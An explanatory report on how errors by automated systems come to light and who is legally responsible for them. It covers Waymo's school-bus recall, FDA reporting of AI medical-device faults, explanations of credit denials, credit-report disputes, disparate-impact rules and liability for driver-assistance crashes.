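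Waymo installed a correction in all its driverless cars between November 5 and 17, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. In late November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company would file a recall for the fix. Waymo decided to do so on December 2 and filed the recall on December 10, for 3,067 vehicles. Because the company owned all the affected cars and had already updated them, the filing mainly put the defect and the remedy on public record, without taking cars off the road. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

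### Did the repair work?

This fault may not explain every case, because some of the dates don't fit. The August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. But Austin's cases go back to the first week of classes in August, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the six known cases in Atlanta from May onwards. A fault that first appeared in the August release cannot have caused a violation in May, so either the cars had more than one fault that affected how they handled school buses, or some of the dates are wrong.

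In early December, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports two or three more violations after the test. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations.

The January 12 case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that met an oncoming school bus on a five-lane street in Austin. The car correctly stopped, and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, but nobody was hurt.

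The November correction could not have prevented this, because it changed what a car does once its software has recognised a loading school bus. Here the software was unsure and relied on a human assistant, who answered wrongly. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. Investigators have not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer. One possible remedy is to require a car to stay stopped whenever its cameras give good evidence of flashing lights, whatever the assistant answers. This would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic behind a broken-down bus, but that is much less harmful than passing a school bus that is loading.

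On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and could lead to another recall. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the filing.

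The finding that most incidents happened after the repair shows that the recall did not solve the problem, but the repair could still have made them less frequent. The fault was widespread for about two months before the repair, while roughly nine months of school have passed since. Suppose there were ten incidents a month before the repair, or 20 in all. If the repair prevented three quarters of them, the remaining 2.5 a month would still have added up to about 22 since then, a majority of the total. A growing fleet and more watchful school districts would also raise the later count.

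Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This can be consistent with the later incidents. If most of them happened before the spring, the recall remedy fell short and subsequent changes worked better.

Austin's figures suggest that a true count of zero would be strong evidence. The district's count rose by five between November 20 and mid-January, or nearly one for each week of school. At that pace, it would have risen by 15 or more between April and early November. But a citation requires a camera and someone willing to pursue the case, and many school buses elsewhere have no cameras, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence about the rest of the fleet.

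Waymo's safety chief had made a stronger claim in December 2025, saying that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In Austin, vehicles of all kinds illegally pass school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's 24 cases made up about 0.7% of the total for the same part of the school year. Its cars did better than other drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered one, and outsiders cannot check the claim without that number.

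The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours every school morning and four every afternoon until the problem was solved. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. But it paused freeway driving after the trouble with freeway construction sites in May 2026. According to the recall report it filed with NHTSA (2026), it began to resume freeway driving only on June 25, nine days after it started installing the new software.

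Unlike a quick correction, a pause works even if the engineers have misunderstood the fault. It also costs more, and Waymo could point out that no child had been hit. These objections to a pause were reasonable in early November, when the company had a diagnosis and a remedy ready. They were much weaker in January, after the remedy and a joint test had both failed to stop the violations. Koopman (2026), in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argues that such repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo checks its quick fixes, and asks why the company did not declare the fixes as recalls from the start.

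### Why missed diagnoses rarely count as device faults

When an automated car passes a stopped school bus, witnesses see it happen, but when software overlooks a tumour, nobody may notice for two years, and even then nobody may report it to a regulator.

The FDA learns of problems with medical devices largely from adverse-event reports. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to file one after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors don't have to. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE without establishing that the device was to blame in each case.

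When detection software misses a cancer, the error comes to light only if several people make checks that their work doesn't normally require. After the diagnosis, someone has to retrieve the earlier mammogram and decide that the tumour was visible on it. They then have to look up what the software displayed that day, which the hospital may not have kept. Even if the hospital treats the case as an error, it is likely to attribute it to the radiologist, who also read the image and saw nothing.

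A further obstacle is that the FDA's rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise to perform as intended. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 80% of cancers, the software is expected to miss 20%, so a single miss does not by itself show a malfunction. If an update then lowers the sensitivity to 70%, in a hospital where 100 screened women a year have cancer, the software will miss about 30 of them instead of 20. The ten extra misses look no different from the others, so a doctor looking at a single case could not tell that the software had got worse.

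A hospital can detect the fault from its total number of misses. If the true sensitivity were 80%, chance would produce 30 or more misses in only about one year in 90. But the hospital has to count its misses, and in Sweden it would have to wait up to two years for the last interval cancers to appear. Case reports are a poor way to find this kind of fault, so a regulator looking for it would need hospitals to send in totals.

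The published reports fit this explanation. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen, Ariel Stern and colleagues examined reports filed up to 2023 on more than 800 AI devices, and found in a 2025 paper that over 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The other devices probably made errors too, but these did not look like device failures to anyone in a position to report them.

Newer counts show a similar pattern. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on its list of AI products, which by then had more than 1,300 entries. At least 115 of the reports mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Reuters also investigated TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received reports of seven TruDi malfunctions before the maker added AI in 2021, and at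 least 100 reports of malfunctions and harm afterwards. The reports are unconfirmed, and the company that now owns TruDi denies that the AI caused any injuries. A surgical injury is usually obvious on the day, and the surgeon knows which device was in use, so these events were much more likely to be reported than a missed tumour.

The FDA also publishes recalls, which for software can be as minor as a patch. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, in a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error of diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices with no published clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

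Early recalls suggest that a proper trial before release would have revealed some faults. Most AI devices reach the US market because they resemble an older device, a route that usually doesn't require testing on patients. The study also found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. Dai and colleagues suspect that investors press these companies to launch products early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units and have more staff handling complaints, so more of their faults are found. If so, the absence of recalls is weak evidence that a small company's product is safe.

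The 60 recalled devices had an average of three recall events each. Some of these will have been for unrelated faults, and others for second attempts at the same repair. The count does not show which are which. The FDA also has no routine measure of sensitivity, which a hospital would need to tell whether a patch had restored the software's performance.

### The reasons a lender must give

Loan applicants, unlike patients and pedestrians, have a right to be told why the decision went against them. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Failure to reach the required score is not an acceptable reason. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

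With a simple score, a lender can work out the reasons by subtraction. The commentary accepts a comparison with the average points of applicants who only just passed, and also a comparison with the average points of all applicants. Here is an invented scoring system with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
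|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | **35** |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 55 | **25** | 60 | **30** |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | **20** | 45 | 25 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 38 | −2 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 203 | 53 | 240 | 90 |

Suppose the lender gives two reasons for the denial. If it compares the applicant with those who just passed, it will cite heavy card use and a short credit history. If it uses all applicants instead, it will cite the payment record and heavy card use. The score and the denial are the same either way, and both lists are lawful. The first list is more useful to someone who wants to apply again, because it is based on the distance to an approval rather than to the average applicant.

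### Why two explanation methods can disagree

Subtraction works because each factor in that system adds its points regardless of the others. In many newer models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so lenders need a more complex method to work out how much each factor contributed to the result.

Suppose software estimates an applicant's risk of default at 14%. The lender rejects anyone above 9%, and a typical approved applicant has a risk of 4%. This applicant's high debts add 4 percentage points to the typical risk on their own. A small down payment and low savings together add another 6 points, but either one alone adds nothing, because a borrower with either a large down payment or ample savings can manage without the other.

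One method changes a single factor to its typical value and measures how far the risk falls. Another method, which uses Shapley values (named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley), starts from the typical applicant, adds the three differences one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the risk. The debts always add 4 points. Whichever of the other two is added later raises the risk by 6 points, so each gets an average of 3.

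| Factor | Fall in risk if only this changes | New risk | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | 4 points | 10%, denied | **4 points** |
| Small down payment | **6 points** | 8%, approved | 3 points |
| Low savings | **6 points** | 8%, approved | 3 points |

The Shapley values attribute the denial mainly to high debts, but an applicant who paid the debts down to a typical level would have a risk of 10% and be denied again. Changing one factor at a time correctly identifies the down payment and the savings, but it overstates the factors' combined effect by attributing a total of 16 points to a 10-point gap.

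Shapley values divide responsibility for the score, while the other method finds what would have changed it, so their results can differ without either calculation being flawed. Real models have dozens of interacting factors, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared widely used explanation methods in 2022 and found that they often identified different inputs as most important to the same prediction. A lender could therefore pick the method that gives the least embarrassing reasons, and an applicant would have no way to know.

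The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that oversees lenders, issued two circulars explaining how it interprets the law when lenders use complex models. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender may not simply tick the nearest item on the sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" is probably too general a reason.

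The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but neither of these circulars was among them. Lenders would have to give specific reasons even without the circulars, because that duty comes from the statute and its regulation, which a circular can only interpret. Neither circular specifies which explanation method lenders must use.

Even if a lender computes the reasons for a denial perfectly, the applicant learns only why the score was low, not whether it was right. Someone who would have repaid but was denied for a short credit history has nothing in the denial letter to dispute, because the stated reason is accurate even though the prediction was wrong.

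### What applicants in the EU can demand

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person only in certain cases, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Usually, the person must also be able to have a human reconsider the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender draws strongly on. In the case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the German bureau SCHUFA. Credit bureaus had argued that they only calculate scores and that banks make the decisions. The court reasoned that this view could leave the person without an explanation, because the bank would not have the information needed to explain the score and the bureau would not have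 to provide it.

Whether a lender relies on a score heavily enough for this to apply is a question of fact. A bank that turns down nearly everyone with a poor score clearly does. It is less clear when an underwriter weighs the score against other documents and often departs from it, as some American mortgage underwriters do with their software's recommendations.

In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract that cost about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, in a form she could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal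 data would have changed the result might be enough.

That suggestion favours the method of changing the inputs over Shapley values. In the invented example, the applicant would learn that typical savings would have led to approval but typical debts would not. Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court replied that a company can't decide for itself to withhold the information. It must submit it to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. This lets an independent expert check the calculation, but only if the applicant pursues a legal dispute, even though the contract at stake may be a €10 phone contract.

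### Errors in credit reports

The affected person is best placed to find a factual error. A borrower, for example, can recognize that a late payment belongs to somebody with a similar name. A US lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must therefore name the company that supplied it. The applicant has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors in it. The credit bureau then normally has 30 days to investigate.

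The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, measured how common errors in credit reports are in a study published in 2013. It had 1,001 people review their reports from the three national bureaus with an expert's help and dispute anything that looked wrong and could affect their credit score.

| | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could matter | 26% |
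| Had a report changed after disputing it | 21% |
| Saw a credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper car loan | 5% |

The share of people with errors in their records is probably nearer 21% than 26%, since a bureau agreed to change something for about 21%. The share harmed as borrowers is nearer 5%, which would still be millions of people if it holds for the whole country. The study is old, and the bureaus have since changed some of their practices, so today's rates could be different.

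Participants had good reason to dispute a debt that wasn't theirs, but none to point out a missed payment that the bureau had failed to record. The study therefore measures errors that hurt borrowers much better than errors that help them, although lenders lose money from the latter. Participants also had an expert to help them check their credit reports. Few people have that help, and many look at their report only after a denial.

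When the commission followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the information was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but a bureau will not find out if it just asks the lender whether its record is correct and accepts the answer.

Correcting a credit report fixes only one person's file. If a credit bureau's software merges the records of people with similar names, each victim has to discover and dispute the mix-up separately, while the software keeps creating new ones. Somebody has to compare many complaints to find that kind of fault.

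### Complaints that others can read

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has collected consumer complaints for years, and most of the recent ones concern credit reports. It forwards each complaint to the company and publishes details such as the company's name, the product and the general type of problem. From 2015 it also published people's own descriptions of what had happened, with their consent and with personal details removed. In 2026 the bureau decided to stop publishing these descriptions.

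Some arguments support the decision. The bureau does not verify the accounts, so a false accusation can harm a company. The details might also let a determined reader identify the person who complained. People who complain are not a representative sample, and some of the text comes from credit-repair firms that send the same wording many times.

But the narratives contained the information needed to recognise a shared fault. A category such as "incorrect information on your report" covers both a mistyped address and a stranger's bankruptcy. If 50 people in different states describe how the same lender's software rejected the same kind of pay stub, a journalist or researcher who reads their accounts can suspect a common cause, much as the Austin district did once it searched its videos for Waymo's cars. A reader who sees only the category and the company's name can't pick those 50 complaints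 out from thousands of others. The bureau and the company can still read the narratives, so the fault may still come to light, but only if one of them looks for it.

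## Who must answer for an error

When someone finds an error, the law determines who has to act on it. It can require someone to prevent errors, for instance by testing a system before release. It can forbid certain treatment, such as denying a loan because of race. It can also require someone to pay for harm. A company can meet one duty and breach another. For example, a carmaker may owe damages after a crash even if the car passed every required test.

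In the US, the duties fall roughly as follows:

| | Prevent errors | Treat people lawfully | Pay for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Lender | Lender | Lender, if it broke a law |
| Mammogram software | Manufacturer, with FDA review; hospital in daily use | Hospital | Doctor or hospital if negligent; manufacturer if the product was defective |
| Driver assistance | Manufacturer | Driver, under traffic law | Driver and manufacturer, often in shares |
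| Robotaxis | Manufacturer and operator | Usually the company, depending on the state | Usually the company or its insurer |

Among people harmed by these errors, creditworthy borrowers have the weakest claim to compensation. If a lender's software overestimates a borrower's risk through an honest error, the lender has probably broken no law and owes nothing, even if the borrower loses a house as a result.

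### When a neutral lending rule is unlawful

A lender may not treat an applicant worse because of race or sex. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral rule can also be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with fewer than three accounts on their credit report. The rule turns away 12% of the sound borrowers in one group and 6% in another. Checking rent payments as well would halve both figures without increasing defaults, but would cost $40 per application (all invented). National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) sets out the test that the US housing department, HUD, adopted in 2013 for such cases:

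1. The challenger proves that the rule has a discriminatory effect.
2. The lender proves that the rule is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest, such as avoiding defaults.
3. The challenger can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

The rent check is a candidate for the third step, but the parties could still argue about whether it is less discriminatory. This is because it cuts the gap between the groups from six points to three, but leaves one group's rate at twice the other's.

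The federal Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing decisions, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. Another federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), covers all credit, including car loans and credit cards. The regulation that implements it had allowed such claims since 1977, under the name "effects test". On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test, effective July 21, and declared that the ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

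*CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, an analysis by the law firm Husch Blackwell, explains the bureau's reasoning. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the housing and age-discrimination laws because those laws contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, which the bureau reads as referring to the lender's intent. The bureau argues that the legislative history the 1977 test drew on cannot override the law's text.

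A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for race. But a model trained on repayment records has no intentions, and its builders may not have meant to discriminate. Under the bureau's reading, the three-account rule in the example would be unlawful only if the lender had designed or applied it to favour or disadvantage a group.

### The lawsuits over the federal rule

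Two housing and community groups and two companies sued the bureau in Washington on May 27. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, their main textual argument is that the Supreme Court used the same words, "on the basis of", in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. That argument is weaker than it may seem because the employment law also contains the phrase "otherwise adversely affect", which the ECOA lacks. The federal appeals court in Washington has already noted this difference, but it left open whether the ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

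The plaintiffs also object to how the bureau made the rule. The bureau allowed about a month for comments and received roughly 64,500, most of them opposed. The two companies have a commercial interest, since they help lenders test for bias. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are working under it for now. The written arguments will not be complete until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit in Boston on October 29.

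A win for either side would not completely settle what the ECOA means. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A rejected applicant can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim and ask a court to reject the bureau's reading.

The rule has less effect on mortgages than on other loans, because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation, including the three-step test, and leaving the question to the courts. It had not completed the repeal by August. Even if it does, the 2015 ruling will stand unless the Supreme Court or Congress undoes it.

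### Illinois and New Jersey go the other way

Some states have made disparate-impact claims easier to win. Under New Jersey rules that took effect on December 15, 2025, once a challenger shows that a mortgage lender's practice disproportionately harms a protected group, the lender must prove that the practice is necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. An alternative can count even if it is more expensive or less efficient, according to Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026), so the lender in the example could not win simply by citing the $40. A lender can also be liable for discrimination that results from a vendor's software.

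| | Who must prove the point about alternatives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the bureau reads it | Nobody, because no such claim exists | In force; two lawsuits pending |
| Fair Housing Act, under HUD's rule | The challenger | HUD has proposed repeal |
| New Jersey, mortgages | The lender | In force; one lawsuit pending |
| Illinois, loans and credit cards | Probably the lender | In force from January 1, 2027 |

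The Illinois entry includes "probably" because the law is less clear than some summaries suggest. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026), a law firm's article, interprets the law as putting the burden of proof on the lender. But the lending provision in Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744* only makes a practice unlawful if a less discriminatory one could serve the same interest, without specifying who must prove this. The act's employment provision expressly puts that burden on the person complaining, which supports the law firm's interpretation of the lending provision.

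The Mortgage Bankers Association sued New Jersey on September 3, 2026. According to National Law Review, the association argues that the rules lack safeguards the Supreme Court requires, because a challenger can rely on national statistics without showing a disparity among the lender's own applicants. Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), which represents the association, adds that lenders will feel pressure to make race-based decisions to get balanced results.

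The objection about statistics is serious because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling calls for a robust causal link between a policy and a disparity. The association's complaint about having to prove a negative is harder to assess. A lender can try hundreds of versions of its model and record the results, but it cannot prove that no better version exists. An applicant is in a worse position, however, with no access to the model or the data, which New Jersey cites as a reason for its choice. A court could reconcile the two concerns by accepting a thorough, documented search as enough.

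### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts has already applied such ideas to a lender's software. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million to settle allegations described in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary human decisions and never tested them for disparate impact.

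Earnest automatically rejected applicants who didn't have at least a green card, without assessing whether they could repay, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*. The company also allegedly let staff override the model without proper controls and gave applicants inaccurate reasons for denials. Under the settlement, Earnest dropped the college variable and the immigration rule, and must report regularly to the state.

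No court ruled on these allegations, so the case does not establish that using a college's default rate is illegal. If the rate helps predict repayment, a court would have had to ask whether the lender could predict it as well from facts about the applicant. The settlement is better evidence of what regulators expect. Massachusetts treated the failure to look for unequal results as a fault in itself, whereas a standard based only on intent gives a lender little legal reason to look.

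### Who checks a lender's model before it is used?

Guidance issued in 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, shaped how large banks validated their credit models. The three main federal bank regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. In its announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, one of the three, says the new guidance covers testing, monitoring and products bought from vendors. The guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

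The guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, including the language models that rated Black and White applicants differently in the experiments described earlier. The regulators consider these technologies too new and fast-changing, and plan to ask for information about how banks use them. The exclusion is partly reasonable, because methods for checking a default probability don't transfer easily to a chatbot that writes a different answer each time. But it leaves lenders without guidance on the models whose behaviour they can predict least. A bank that uses one must still obey lending law, including the duty to give specific reasons for a denial.

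Many mortgage lenders are not banks, so contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cover more lenders than this guidance does. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which took effect in early August, requires lenders that use AI to make or service loans for the company to have written policies on AI risks, with a named owner who reviews them at least once a year. Lenders must also hold their vendors to equally protective standards and tell Fannie Mae on request which AI they use and why. Freddie Mac's conditions, in force since March, also require lenders to watch for attacks such as tampering with a model's data.

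These conditions have more force than the bank guidance because a lender that breaches its contract risks losing its largest buyers. But they regulate the lender's procedures and set no maximum error rate. A lender could write a policy, put someone in charge and hold an annual review, and still use a model that predicts poorly for people with little credit history.

Oversight of the two companies themselves has become lighter. ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA finalizes repeal of fair lending rule* (2026) reports that their regulator repealed a 2024 fair-lending rule, effective March 9, 2026. Among other things, the rule had required the companies to certify compliance and set fair-lending standards for their boards.

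### How medical software reaches the market

A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell mammogram software in the US. Most AI devices get clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need approval, which requires much stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

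Medical software changes more often than physical instruments do. Normally, a manufacturer must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead ask the agency to agree to certain changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry.

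For example, a plan might let a company retrain its mammogram-reading software on images from a new X-ray machine, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 80% and specificity above 90%. If an update met both thresholds, the company could release it without another review. Letting the software clear women without a radiologist would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. Such a plan speeds up improvements, but how well it protects patients depends on the test set. If the set contains few women with dense breasts, an update could make the software less accurate for them and still pass.

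Some medical software needs no review at all. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a doctor's decision is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

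Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it always needs FDA review. The agency's January 2026 guidance widened the exemption in practice. The FDA had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce its requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is convenient for doctors, who gain little from a list padded with bad options. But a single answer is easier to accept without thinking, and the automation-bias experiments give reason to doubt that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so.

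Sepsis alarms show that hospitals can start using a type of AI tool long before regulators authorise one. The FDA authorised its first AI sepsis tool, from the company Prenosis, in April 2024, about six years after Epic released its sepsis predictor to hospitals.

The exemption covers only software for professionals, so health chatbots for the public do not qualify. But software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, although people ask it whether they need a doctor.

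### When a doctor follows or rejects the software

The Supreme Court held in 1996 that FDA clearance of a medical device generally leaves injured patients free to sue the manufacturer under state law, and in 2008 that full FDA approval blocks many such suits. Patients more often sue the doctor or the hospital. They usually have to prove that the care fell below the standard expected of a competent professional and that this caused the injury.

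Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the consequences for AI advice in 2019. Of the possible combinations, four end in harm to the patient:

| Software recommends | Was it right? | Doctor's response | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care | No | Follows it | Yes |

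A doctor's liability depends on whether they gave standard care, and whether the software was right does not change it by itself. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore use the software to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange advice but discourages doctors from following correct advice that goes beyond current practice, where the software could help most. Liability may change if using AI becomes part of standard care.

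Software's findings may affect whether jurors hold a doctor responsible for an error. In an experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people judged a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when software had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the software had missed it too. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they also learned how often such flags were false.

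That information matters a great deal in screening. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did not recall 61% of the women whose scores were in the top 1%. Most of those decisions were right, but if one of these women later developed cancer, there would be a record that a radiologist overruled a warning. Jurors who see only her case are judging with the outcome bias described earlier. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit will recall more healthy women, which can lower the threshold for recall without any hospital deciding to do so.

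### Cars that certify themselves

US car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and do not need federal approval for a new model. NHTSA can test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and, under FMVSS 127, will cover automatic emergency braking, but none tests whether an automated driving system can drive well. States decide whether such cars may operate on their roads, and their requirements differ widely.

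This arrangement depends on companies reporting honestly. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies that joined would have undergone independent assessments of their safety processes and reported more data, in return for an easier route to certain exemptions from vehicle standards. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Outsiders therefore still have no federal assessment of how a company decides that its software is safe enough. Waymo's repeated fixes to how its software handles school buses had raised that question.

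When a car breaks a traffic law, police normally ticket the driver. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance if the car is driverless. The notice creates a record for the state's regulator, but it is not an ordinary fine.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving cars before they are in use. The government must authorise a self-driving vehicle, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the car drives itself, a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for things such as insurance, and must take over if the car gives them proper notice. A car with nobody in charge must have a licensed operator.

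The act requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because the standard includes "careful", a company whose car hit a child outside a school would have to defend the car's speed beforehand as well as its braking.

Under a 2018 British law, the insurer must compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove which line of code failed. Much of the 2024 act is not yet in force, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

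### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts decide who is at fault after a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

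Tesla argued that no car could have prevented a crash caused by a distracted driver pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

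0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but Tesla could still appeal.

The share of damages a manufacturer must pay affects prevention as well as compensation. Suppose a better driver-monitoring system would cost a manufacturer $60 million and prevent $100 million of harm. The system is worth installing, but a manufacturer that expects to pay for only 33% of the harm would save only $33 million in damages, so it has no financial reason to install it. Punitive damages can correct this, though they are too unpredictable to do so precisely.

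One jury's verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver was obviously at fault, though it does not bind other courts and concerns software from 2019. Engineers can foresee inattention from evidence such as Volvo's test-track trials, in which drivers saw an obstacle and still waited for the car to brake.

### European rules for AI and for products

The European Union's AI Act puts many of the duties to prevent errors into a single law. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The provider, usually the maker, must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as a bank or hospital, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary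 competence and authority. Before using a credit-scoring system, a bank must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

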